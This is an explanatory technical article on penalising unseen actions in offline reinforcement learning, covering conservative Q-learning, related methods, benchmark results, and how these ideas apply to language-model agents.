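# Penalising unseen actions in offline reinforcement learning and in language-model agents

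## Why actions missing from the data are a problem

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-maker from a fixed record of past actions and their outcomes, such as a hospital's treatment histories, a robot arm's logs, or the transcripts of an online shop's sales chat. The training algorithm learns a rule for acting from this record without trying any new actions. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning.

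Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which is fine in a video game. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that this is a worse idea when the environment consists of real patients, customers or students. Nobody has an accurate simulator of them, and a program that experiments freely can do serious damage early on, when it has learned little. Training on records of what staff already do avoids these experiments.

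A log covers only what people happened to do. The popular learning algorithms must estimate how good every available action is, and their estimates for actions missing from the log can be far too high. One family of methods counters this by penalising such actions. Researchers developed it on simulated robots and games, and have since applied it to language models.

### Situations, actions and values

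*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard vocabulary in full. A *situation* (papers say "state") is whatever the decision-maker can observe when it has to choose, such as a robot's joint angles or a patient's symptoms. An *action* is what it does next. Each action is followed by a *reward*, which is a number that scores the immediate result, and then by a new situation. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced the recorded actions, such as a doctor, an older program, or a mixture. Its *support* in a given situation is the set of actions that it takes there with more than zero probability. An *unseen action* (papers say "out-of-distribution") is one that is absent from the record for situations like the present one. An unseen action can still be inside the support,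 because a short record can miss some of the actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes.

The *action value*, or Q-value, is the expected total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation and then following some policy, often the best one. Rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less.

One can evaluate a new policy without action values by giving more weight to the recorded episodes that the policy would have been likely to produce, but this method breaks down over many steps. Jiang and Xie show that the data it needs can grow like C^H, where H is the number of steps and C is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the behaviour policy's. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin flip and the new policy always picks the first, C is 2,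 and C^H is about a million over twenty steps, even though there is only one situation. Action values avoid this growth because they pool all the data about a situation, however the decision-maker reached it.

Algorithms learn action values with the Bellman update, which Q-learning, the best-known method of this type, writes as

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of action *a* in situation *s* is the reward *r* that followed it, plus the discounted value of the best action *a′* in the next situation *s′*. The record contains *s*, *a*, *r* and *s′*, but not *a′*, which can be any action possible in *s′*, whether or not anyone ever took it there. A neural network that stores the values will output a number for any of these actions.

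### How one bad estimate spreads

Suppose a task has two situations, A and then B. The data contain one action in A, which earns nothing and leads to B, and one action in B, which is worth 1. The network has learned the value of the action in B correctly. Five other actions are possible in B, but nobody tried them. All five are worth 0, and the network's estimates of their values are random errors.

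| Action in B | In the record? | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | no | 0 | −1.6 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | no | 0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | no | 0 | −1.5 |
| 6 | no | 0 | 0.4 |

The five errors average exactly zero, so the network has no overall tendency to overestimate. But the update uses the highest of the five estimates, which is 2.4. With γ at 0.9, the action in A gets a value of 2.16 instead of the correct 0.9. A situation one step before A would get 1.94 instead of 0.81, even though that step is recorded correctly. The finished policy picks action 4 in B and earns nothing, whereas copying the recorded behaviour would have earned 1.

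Having more actions to choose from makes this worse. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, the largest of five errors averages 1.2 standard deviations and the largest of a thousand averages 3.2, even though the network is no less accurate on any single action.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the underlying problem *extrapolation error*, meaning unrealistic values for combinations of situation and action that the data do not cover. They also noted that maximising over these errors can produce a lasting overestimate even if the errors are not biased upwards. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, showed that the total error after a round of updates is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the worst error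 at the next step. If each round adds the same new error, the bound settles at that error divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 times that error when γ is 0.99.

The effect is large in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained an offline agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, an algorithm that adjusts a policy towards whichever actions a value network scores highest. They used three different records of a million steps each: everything another agent had done during a highly exploratory training run, the demonstrations of a trained expert, and the live experience of a second DDPG agent learning at the same time. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The live-experience result is the most informative because both agents ran the same algorithm on identical data and only one of them chose the actions, yet the gap was wide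 in every trial. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The policy's actual returns were negative, but its estimated values were hugely positive, reaching around ten billion in some cases according to Kumar and Singh (2021) in *Offline reinforcement learning*. Enlarging the dataset did not fix the problem, although it looks like overfitting in that performance first rises and then collapses during training.

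This failure does not always occur. Levine and colleagues cite a robot-grasping system that learned well from about 500,000 logged attempts using a form of Q-learning, though further practice on the robot improved it considerably. They note that ordinary methods can do very well on data from a uniformly random policy, because such data leave no action unseen. Learning from narrow data is harder. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on Atari games, with all the data from a single behaviour policy, the existing algorithms performed worse than that policy.

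### Why trying the action would fix it

An online learner with the same table would take action 4 in B, receive 0, and revise 2.4 downwards. After a few tries the maximum would be 1.0 again, and the values of earlier states would then be corrected too. Overestimates can even help an online learner, because they send it to places it has not explored, a strategy called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The offline learner has no row for action 4 and can never get one, so more training only repeats the update with the wrong value.

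Levine and colleagues describe a related problem with unfamiliar situations. A policy trained to imitate perfect examples errs with some probability ε in situations like those in its data. One mistake can lead it into a situation the data never covered, where it may keep making mistakes. Over H steps, the best general guarantee on the number of mistakes grows with H²ε, or with Hε if the learner can also gather correct examples in the situations it gets itself into. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, Hε is one mistake, while H²ε is 100, which is no useful guarantee because the policy takes only 100 steps.

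### Three remedies

The first family of fixes is the *policy constraint*, which keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy without changing the values. One example is batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), developed by Fujimoto and colleagues. It trains a generative model on the recorded actions and draws several candidate actions from it for the current situation. A second network adjusts each candidate slightly, and BCQ takes the one with the highest Q-value. The method ranges from plain imitation, with one candidate and no adjustment, to ordinary Q-learning, with very many candidates and unlimited adjustment. For deterministic environments and data made up of whole episodes, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a tabular version converges to a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy. In their robot experiments, BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy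 on every task, including one whose demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues thought it too strict to require the learned policy to resemble the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy is close to uniform, the learned policy will also act nearly at random, even when the best action is clear from the data. Their own method, BEAR, aims to constrain only the support. It rules out actions whose probability under the behaviour policy falls below a threshold and leaves the policy free to concentrate on any of the rest. In practice it approximates this by comparing samples of actions. A low threshold admits poorly covered actions and their errors, while a high one may exclude the best policy. They reported that BCQ generally failed to improve much on the behaviour policy, while BEAR did improve when the data came from a mediocre or random one. The uniform-policy example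 is sound regardless of its source, but the comparison with BCQ comes from the developers of a rival method, and the tutorial by Levine and colleagues that repeats the argument has the same four authors.

A different approach lowers the values and lets the policy follow them. Conservative Q-learning does this with a conservative penalty, an extra training term that pushes down the values of actions the policy might choose and pushes up those of recorded actions. This avoids having to model the behaviour policy, which is difficult when the log mixes many people's habits. Levine and colleagues noted that with little data the penalty can set the values of rarely recorded actions too low, and they suspected that excessive pessimism was one of the bigger obstacles to better results.

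The third approach, *pessimistic value iteration*, subtracts from each estimate an amount that reflects how little evidence stands behind it. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) presents this as the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign flipped. Where situations and actions are few enough to count, the rule is roughly

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \hat{V}_{\text{next}}(s,a) - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

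Here the first two terms are the estimated reward and the estimated value of what follows, *n* is the number of times that action appears in the record for that situation, and *c* grows with how variable the outcomes are. The penalty must be large enough to cover, with high probability, the estimation error for all situations and actions at once. With *c* at 1, the penalty is 1.0 for an action seen once, 0.1 for one seen a hundred times, and 0.01 for one seen ten thousand times. An action with no observations gets the largest penalty allowed, which normally ranks it last. In the example above, if action 1 appears a hundred times in the record, its value falls to 0.9 and action 4 falls far below that, so the policy chooses action 1 and gets a reward of 1.

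This version comes with the clearest guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) treats it as standard that the learned policy's shortfall from the best one also shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, and obtains the same rate when the algorithm must infer rewards from people's choices. The guarantees weaken when the data seldom contain the actions that the best policy would take, as in the bound reviewed in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025). If the data contain none of those actions, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, according to Steier's *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Counting also stops working once a neural network has to generalise across situations that never repeat exactly. Levine and colleagues observe that reliable uncertainty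 estimates are then very hard to get, and that offline learning needs better ones than exploration does, because an exploring agent can try an action it has overrated and learn that it is bad.

### Correcting estimates and avoiding harm

Kumar and Singh call giving unseen outcomes low values a "safe" strategy (their quotation marks). Safe here means that the algorithm will not overestimate the reward it will collect. Penalising unseen actions has no direct connection with safety in the ordinary sense of doing no damage.

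Suppose a hospital's reward counts only whether a patient goes home within a week, and its doctors routinely prescribe a drug that gets people home but ruins their kidneys ten years later. The drug appears thousands of times in the records, and its estimated value is high and, for that reward, accurate, so none of the three remedies discourages its use. If there are also two treatments that nobody at the hospital has tried, one lethal and the other better than anything in use, a count-based penalty lowers the estimated value of both by the same amount.

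Better reward estimates reduce the need for a penalty to correct them, but they don't necessarily prevent harm. Someone who could predict rewards perfectly would not need the penalty, yet could still choose the kidney drug, because the reward leaves out the damage. Avoiding harm requires a reward that accounts for it, a rule against it, or a record in which an action's absence is a sign of danger. Careful doctors avoid lethal doses, so a dose that never appears in their records may well be missing for good reason. If the recorded actions were chosen at random, or by people who never had occasion to use a particular treatment, that treatment's absence is little evidence of danger. How far a penalty on unseen actions also protects against harm therefore depends on how the record was produced and why actions are missing from it.

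### Actions made of text

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A language-model agent is such a model connected to software that carries out some of its output, such as shell commands or database queries, and returns the results to the model as more text. The situation is then all the text so far. Levine and colleagues already treat goal-directed conversation as a decision problem of this kind. Their example is a shop's chatbot that is meant to make a sale and could learn from recorded conversations between customers and human staff.

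In a language-model agent, an action can be a token, a whole message or a *tool call*, meaning one structured command such as a file deletion or a query. If it is a token, the set of possible actions is fixed, typically at tens of thousands, but a single reply takes hundreds of decisions and an error at the end has to propagate back through many steps. If it is a whole message, there are few decisions but practically unlimited options, so an algorithm can take the maximum only over a handful of sampled candidates. Tool calls are usually short, and they are how an agent acts on the computer and can break something. Few of them recur word for word after the same history, so whoever designs the training has to decide which ones count as unseen.

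## Conservative Q-learning on simulated robots and Atari games

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) presented conservative Q-learning (CQL) as about 20 lines of code added to standard algorithms. The researchers aimed to estimate a policy's future reward without ever exceeding what the policy would really collect. Training on such an estimate can make a policy too cautious, but it should also steer the policy away from actions like number 4 in the earlier example, which looked good only because of a random error.

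### Lowering some values and raising others

Ordinary training moves the network's value for each recorded action towards a target *y*, as in the Bellman update. The simplest version of CQL also minimises the average value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\mu}\left[Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\left(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

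*D* is the dataset and α sets the strength of the penalty. μ can include unseen actions, but the states all come from the dataset, because the Bellman update never uses the value of a state outside it. The trained policy may still reach such states when deployed.

Suppose the values sit in a table with a separate entry for each situation and action. Write β for the behaviour policy's probability of taking an action, as estimated from the record. The squared error pulls an entry towards *y* with a force proportional to β, and the penalty pushes it down with force αμ. The two balance at

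$$Q = y - \alpha\,\frac{\mu}{\beta}$$

This lowers every recorded action that μ includes, even one whose value the data show clearly. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a second term, which raises the values of recorded actions in proportion to how often they occur. The part of the objective multiplied by α becomes the average value under μ minus the average value under β, and the balance point moves to

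$$Q = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

An action now loses value only if μ picks it more often than the behaviour policy did, and gains value if μ picks it less often.

Suppose a task lasts one step, so the target is just the reward. In the record, action A appears 80% of the time with a reward of 1.0, and action B appears 20% of the time with a reward of 0.5. Action C never appears. Let α be 0.5.

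| Action | β | μ | Reward | Value with the lowering term only | Value with both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | unknown | falls without limit | falls without limit |

With both terms, A's value rises by 0.25 because μ picks A half as often as it appears in the record, and B's value falls by 0.5 because μ picks B twice as often as it appears there. The learned difference between them is 1.25, compared with a real difference of 0.5.

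C appears in the penalty but not in the squared error, so nothing balances the downward push. If each update moves an entry by 0.1 times the force on it, C's value falls by 0.01 per update, or by 100 after 10,000 updates. The calculation does not use C's true reward, so the value falls at the same rate whether C would have earned 0 or 1,000.

An action can still get a low value when the record contains a few successes with it. If C made up 1% of the record and earned 2.0 every time, twice as much as A, its value would still be 2.0 − 0.5 × (0.2/0.01 − 1), or −7.5.

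### The practical form

A fixed μ is convenient for arithmetic, but the actions that need watching are the ones the policy might choose, and these change during training. Kumar and colleagues let μ change too. At each update they take the μ that makes the penalty largest, with a bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and the penalty becomes

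$$\alpha\left(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right)$$

The first term, log-sum-exp, is a smoothed maximum, so minimising it lowers the highest estimates most. If the current estimates are 1.0 for A, 0.5 for B and 2.0 for C, C receives 63% of the downward push. If C's estimate were −1.0 instead, it would receive 8%.

The downward push on unseen actions is therefore strongest for those with the highest estimated values. This makes sense if high estimates for unseen actions are mostly errors, as they were in the earlier example. But the push depends only on the estimate, so it lowers a correct high estimate as much as an equally high mistaken one.

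In the three-action task this form leaves A at about 1.07 and B at about 0.24. C still falls without limit, but more and more slowly, because its share of the downward push shrinks as its value falls. With the same step size as before, it falls from 2.0 to about −4.8 after 10,000 updates and −11.7 after ten million.

Atari games have few possible actions, so a program can compute the sum over actions exactly. A robot's joints have a continuous range of settings, so Kumar and colleagues estimated the sum from ten actions drawn uniformly at random and ten drawn from the current policy. The estimate becomes noisy when there are many joints, so they also tested a variant that weights actions by the previous version of the policy. This variant trained more steadily on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom.

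### Why values stop falling in practice

Training ends, often after a million updates, and C's entry stays wherever it is then. The policy only compares values, so once C is well below A, it matters little whether C ends at −5 or −500.

Kumar and colleagues also describe two explicit limits. No real value can exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, so a programmer can clip the estimates at, for example, twice that amount in either direction. The second limit, τ, applies to the gap between the smoothed maximum and the average value of the recorded actions. The algorithm raises α when the gap is larger than τ and lets α shrink towards zero when it is smaller, which switches the penalty off. Kumar and colleagues set τ to 10 for the walking robots and 5 for the robot hand and a kitchen task. On the hardest maze tasks, this version did far better than one with a fixed α.

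A neural network also limits how far an unseen action's value falls, because its parameters affect many actions at once. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the network can only represent C as the average of A and B. With the original fixed μ, the best fit is then 1.19 for A, −0.25 for B and 0.47 for C. Lowering C any further would worsen the fit to the recorded rewards. C's value still doesn't depend on its own reward, only on the recorded actions it resembles. A new action can therefore keep a high value if the network treats it as similar to a successful recorded one, but this does not limit the fall for an equally good action that resembles nothing in the record.

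### What the theorems promise

If α is large enough, the lowering term alone makes every estimated value a lower bound on the true value. Adding the raising term removes this guarantee for single actions. In the example, A's estimated value of 1.25 is higher than its true value of 1.0. The average estimated value of the actions the policy takes is still a lower bound on their true average, provided that μ is the policy itself. Kumar and colleagues accept this because training relies on the policy's overall value, and the bound on it is tighter. They also proved that the raising term must use the behaviour policy. If it raises actions in any other proportions, the lower bound can fail for some policy.

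They then proved that, for a large enough α, CQL widens the gap in Q-values between recorded actions and actions that are likely under μ. This makes the policy more robust, because a random error must be larger before an unseen action overtakes the recorded ones. However, a good unseen action must also be much better than the recorded ones to overtake them.

The size of the penalty has a simple formula. In a single-step task, and with no sampling error, the estimated value of a policy π is its true value minus

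$$\alpha\left(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the chi-squared divergence of π from the behaviour policy. Researchers also use this divergence to keep language models close to a reference model. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and 1/β − 1 when π always takes the same action. In the example, that gives 0.25 for always choosing A and 4 for always choosing B. It is 99 for an action that makes up 1% of the record and infinite for an unseen action. In longer tasks, the penalty accumulates over the situations the policy visits.

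Under the same formula, if CQL could optimise perfectly with α at 0.5, its policy would pick A 88% of the time and B 12% of the time, although always picking A would earn more. If C made up 1% of the record, taken from B's share, and earned 2.0, the policy would pick C about 2% of the time. C would have to earn about 50 to be picked half the time. This pull towards the record does not depend on whether the recorded rewards are right.

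The last guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy by no more than a certain margin, and it can be better. The margin shrinks as the record contains more examples of each situation, and grows with the square root of the number of possible actions and as γ approaches 1.

These proofs assume a table of values and an α large enough to outweigh sampling error. To simplify the derivation, they also assume that the behaviour policy has taken every possible action in every recorded situation at least occasionally. The example breaks this last assumption, which affects even the values of the recorded actions. The learned values of A and B average 1.0 over the record, although the behaviour policy earned 0.9, because μ puts 20% of its probability on C and so pushes down less on A and B. For the log-sum-exp form, the lower bound also requires the policy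 to change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues trained the policy with smaller steps than the value network. They extended the lower bound to simple linear models and, under a common approximation, to neural networks, but left a full analysis of deep networks to later work.

### Tests on simulated robots

Most of the experiments used D4RL, a public collection of recorded data for simulated robots. Its scores are scaled so that a policy acting at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100, though a policy can score outside that range. Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with plain imitation (training a network to copy the recorded actions) and policy-constraint methods such as BEAR. They averaged CQL's results over four training runs.

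*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested its lower bound by comparing each algorithm's estimate of its policy's value with the return the policy then achieved. On three datasets from the one-legged Hopper, CQL's estimates were between 7 and 43 points too low. Without the term that raises the values of actions in the dataset, they were between 23 and 157 points too low. BEAR's estimates were between 4 and 1,399 points too high. Training two value networks and using the lower estimate, a common precaution, gave estimates at least 3.7 million points too high.

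"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" also compares the learned values of random and recorded actions. When BEAR was trained on expert data from Hopper, the highest-valued random action had a higher value than the recorded action, and the gap grew throughout training until the policy deteriorated. With CQL, the recorded action generally had the higher value. This supports the claim that constraining only the policy can leave errors in the value network uncorrected.

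The table gives scores for a selection of tasks. "Best constraint method" is the highest score among BEAR and two versions of BRAC, a similar method. The CQL column gives scores for the log-sum-exp form.

| Task and data | Imitation | Best constraint method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, from a mediocre policy | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| HalfCheetah, from an expert | 107.0 | 108.2 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert mixed | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
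| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 34.4 | 8.1 | 37.5 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, cloned data | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |
| Robot hand opening a door, human data | 0.5 | −0.3 | 9.9 |

On the walking and running robots, CQL did about as well as the best earlier method when all the data came from one policy. Its large advantages came on data from a mixture of policies. On Walker2d data that combined random and expert behaviour, for example, it scored 91.1 and the next best method scored 2.7. Imitation does badly on such data because it copies the bad actions as well as the good ones. CQL adds little when the data is already good. Imitation beat it on HalfCheetah's expert data and scored within a point of it on Hopper's.

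The comparison on Walker2d's mixture of mediocre and expert data looks unreliable. Each of the five rival methods is listed with exactly the same score there as on another Walker2d dataset, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The row for the mixture gives imitation 11.3 and CQL 98.7. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reran imitation on this task, possibly with a newer release of the data, and it scored 90.1.

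The AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, give the strongest evidence for learning action values instead of only imitating the recorded actions. The recorded runs are mostly poor, and a successful route has to combine pieces of several of them. Imitation can do this only by chance. Learning action values makes it possible to do this deliberately, because a good outcome late in one run raises the value of any earlier step that leads to the same place, including steps in other runs. Imitation scored 65.0 on the simplest maze and zero on the medium and large ones. CQL scored between 54 and 61 on the medium mazes and about 15 on the large ones. The only other method to score above zero on any of these was BEAR, with 8.0 on one medium maze.

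CQL's results are weaker on Adroit, a set of robot-hand tasks. CQL was the only offline method to beat imitation on the human demonstrations, as Kumar and colleagues stress, but apart from the pen task all its scores there were below 10, and its scores for moving a ball to a target were below 1. On cloned data, which mixes human demonstrations with the output of an imitating policy, imitation turned the pen much better than either version of CQL. In Kim and Oh's figures, imitation totals 93.9 over all eight hand tasks and CQL 93.6. In the kitchen task, where a robot arm has to operate several objects in order, CQL scored between 44 and 51 on three datasets, and imitation between 34 and 48.

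### Tests on Atari games

The Atari experiments used the log of a game-playing agent that had learned online. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on 1% and on 10% of this log and compared it with two Q-learning methods that have no penalty, QR-DQN and REM. The scores below are points in each game.

| Game | Best rival, 1% | CQL, 1% | Best rival, 10% | CQL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −6.9 | 19.3 | 15.1 | 18.5 |
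| Breakout | 11.0 | 61.1 | 151.2 | 269.3 |
| Qbert | 383.6 | 14,012.0 | 8,624.3 | 13,855.6 |
| Seaquest | 672.9 | 779.4 | 3,936.6 | 3,674.1 |
| Asterix | 386.5 | 592.4 | 189.2 | 156.3 |

CQL scored highest on all five games with 1% of the data, by a factor of 36 on Qbert, and on three games with 10%. The penalty helped most when data were scarce, which fits the idea that it corrects errors caused by missing data. Kumar and colleagues set α to 4 for the 1% sample and 1 for the 10% sample, in line with their theory that the α needed for a lower bound shrinks as data accumulate. On Asterix, CQL scored lower with the larger sample, but it is hard to tell why because α changed too. Kumar and colleagues did not report imitation results for these games, so it is unclear how much of CQL's score imitation alone would have reached.

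### The cost on mixed and mediocre data

CQL keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which prevents overestimates but also holds the policy back when that behaviour is poor. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built datasets of a million steps by mixing expert and random behaviour on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. They raised the random share from 50% to 90% in ten-point steps and trained CQL on each mixture. CQL's scores fell as the random share rose.

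The chi-squared formula suggests one reason. Suppose the expert and the random policy both visited a situation, but the random policy never took the expert's action there. If half the data for that situation are expert data, the penalty for always acting like the expert is (1/0.5 − 1)α, or α. If a tenth are expert data, the penalty is 9α, even though the expert's action is just as good.

This can only be part of the explanation. The datasets were all the same size, so the one with 90% random data contained a fifth as many expert steps as the one with 50%, which would make learning harder for any method. The expert and random steps also seem to overlap little. When Zhang and colleagues sorted a 90% random mixture into two clusters by situation, action and reward, one cluster captured about 95% of the expert steps and almost none of the random ones. They attributed the difficulty to the imbalance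 itself, since an algorithm that draws training examples uniformly seldom draws the rare good ones.

The remedy sampled the smaller clusters more often, gave them more weight, and multiplied the raising term by 1 + δ to bring the lower bound closer to the true value. On the Walker2d and HalfCheetah mixtures, scores then fell much more slowly as random data increased. On Hopper, the method was about level with CQL and slightly ahead only at 90% random data. Part of CQL's drop in score was therefore avoidable, but the experiment does not separate the effect of a weaker penalty from the effect of showing the network more expert data.

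On the standard D4RL tasks, the combined method raised the score on mediocre Hopper data from 58.0 to 96.8, and on Walker2d data recorded during an agent's training from 26.7 to 46.2. On Walker2d's expert data it scored 108.3, well below the 153.9 that Kumar and colleagues had reported for CQL. However, Kim and Oh got only 108.5 when they reran CQL on this task, so the original figure may have been unusual. There is a limit to how far δ can raise the bound. When Zhang and colleagues tried large values of δ on two tasks, the estimated values grew towards infinity and the reward fell to almost nothing, while small values made the method too cautious and it also performed badly.

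### Milder penalties

Several later methods still lower the value of unseen actions but use a milder penalty. Mildly Conservative Q-learning, by Lyu and colleagues (2022), uses a model of the behaviour policy to decide how to treat unseen actions. Kim and Oh compared it with CQL, imitation and their own method, Conservative Peng's Q(λ) (CPQL). The table averages each method's scores by type of data. The first five rows each cover the three walking and running robots.

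| Data | Imitation | CQL | Mildly Conservative Q-learning | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 2.4 | 10.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 |
| Mediocre policy | 56.1 | 57.8 | 77.9 | 85.4 |
| Log of an agent's training up to mediocre | 24.8 | 72.0 | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Mediocre and expert mixed | 62.7 | 96.4 | 104.3 | 106.5 |
| Expert policy | 102.1 | 100.4 | 104.9 | 108.0 |
| AntMaze (six tasks) | 20.0 | 50.6 | 46.4 | 66.3 |
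| Robot hand (eight tasks) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 20.8 |

The second row shows the drawback of strong pessimism most clearly. On data from a mediocre policy, CQL did barely better than copying that policy, while the milder methods gained 20 points or more from the same data. On expert data, all four methods scored within eight points of one another, because staying close to an expert is a good strategy.

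A milder penalty was not always better. In the mazes, Mildly Conservative Q-learning scored lower than CQL overall, with 2.5 and 7.5 points on the two large mazes compared with CQL's 15.8 and 14.9. The table is also limited as evidence because Kim and Oh developed CPQL, took some of the rival scores from earlier publications and produced others themselves.

CPQL keeps CQL's penalty and changes the target *y*. The usual target combines one recorded reward with the network's estimate of the value of the policy's next action. CPQL uses recorded rewards from up to five steps and blends them with the network's estimates, in proportions set by a number λ. In theory, this converges to the value of a mixture that follows the behaviour policy a fraction λ of the time and the learned policy otherwise. Because the target depends more on recorded rewards, errors about unseen actions affect it less and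 a smaller α is enough.

Kim and Oh also showed that CQL's scores on Walker2d vary widely with α, and they cite three earlier studies that found the same sensitivity. CPQL's scores varied less. Sensitivity to α matters more offline, because the obvious way to choose α is to test the resulting policies on the real robot, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. In Kim and Oh's tests of continuing training online, policies trained with CQL also lost more performance at the start when α was larger. CPQL needs whole recorded runs, however, and Kim and Oh warn that on poor data the recorded rewards can harm its learning, in which case the ordinary one-step target may be better.

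### Penalties that depend on distance

Other recent methods vary the strength of the penalty according to how unfamiliar an action is. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, Wanjari (2026) measured how far each recorded pair of situation and action lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the data. The closest 30% receive no penalty, and the rest lose an amount of reward that grows with distance. Wanjari added this penalty to implicit Q-learning, which trains on recorded actions without estimating the value of unseen ones.

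On Hopper data logged during an agent's training, implicit Q-learning with the penalty scored 98.9 points, compared with 82.6 for CQL and 80.1 for implicit Q-learning alone, and its scores varied much less between runs. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the differences from CQL were within the variation between runs. The comparison covers only these three tasks, with five runs each. Unlike CQL's penalty, this one is computed in advance and only for the recorded data, so it lowers the estimated values of rare recorded actions but never acts directly on unseen ones.

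Wanjari also tested the method on hospital records of sepsis treatment. In patients' last few recorded steps, the policy matched the clinicians' decisions 86% of the time, compared with 75% for implicit Q-learning, but over whole treatments it matched them less often (64% compared with 69%). These figures don't measure whether patients would have done better under the policy.

In *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhou, Luo and Huang (2026) modified CQL by training a second network to score how familiar an action is, from 0 to 1, and weakening the penalty for familiar actions. Their first formula multiplied the full penalty by one minus this score, but most actions scored so high that the penalty almost vanished. They replaced this formula with a curve adjusted to the typical scores in each dataset.

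They also let the algorithm consult an oracle during training. It can submit pairs of actions, one from the record and one proposed by the policy, and the oracle states which is better. The oracle is meant to be a human expert, but in their experiments it was the value network of a stronger policy that had some online training. This could make up for CQL's lack of information about the true value of action C, since someone who knows the task can say that C is good without anyone trying it.

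But Zhou and colleagues found that combining such answers with CQL's raising term can cause errors. If the oracle prefers an action far from the data, the raising term increases that action's estimated value, and there are no rewards nearby to check the estimate against. The policy then moves towards that region and the errors spread through later updates, even if the oracle was right about the action. Their algorithm therefore discards candidate actions that score as too unfamiliar before asking the oracle about them. A setting controls how far from the data the algorithm may look. Looking further allows larger possible gains but makes training less stable.

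## Safe behaviour learned from wrong rewards

The experiments described so far used rewards that measured the task correctly. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced those rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data. Many of the resulting policies still walked well, and some kept a simulated robot upright for longer than policies trained on the true rewards. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism, which they say gives the algorithms a "survival instinct". A pessimistic algorithm penalises whatever is missing from the data, so it learns to stay within what the data covers. That is enough to do well if the recorded behaviour mostly leads to good outcomes.

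This result is the strongest evidence that penalising unfamiliar actions can keep a policy safe without information about what is unsafe. The strength of the evidence depends on what besides pessimism contributed to the result.

### A grid with lava

The simplest demonstration uses a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in a corner and has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for every other move. The dataset contains 500 episodes: 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route that runs into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches lava, but successful episodes continue for all 20 steps, with the agent staying on the key.

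Imitation copied the most common route, which led into the lava, and scored −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration scored 0.92, the best possible, with the true rewards and with each of the three wrong ones.

The safe behaviour is surprising under the negated rewards, which give 1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key. The dataset contains no actions after the agent touches the lava. The algorithm gives any state with no recorded next action a value below the lowest possible total reward, which outweighs the 1 earned there. The Bellman update carries this low value back along the route to the lava. Only the route to the key has recorded steps all the way to the end, so the algorithm picks that one. The count-based part of the penalty played no role because the grid is deterministic.

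So the useful information came from the stopping rule, not the rewards. If the lava episodes had continued to step 20 like the others, the data would have covered both routes in full, and the negated rewards would have favoured the lava.

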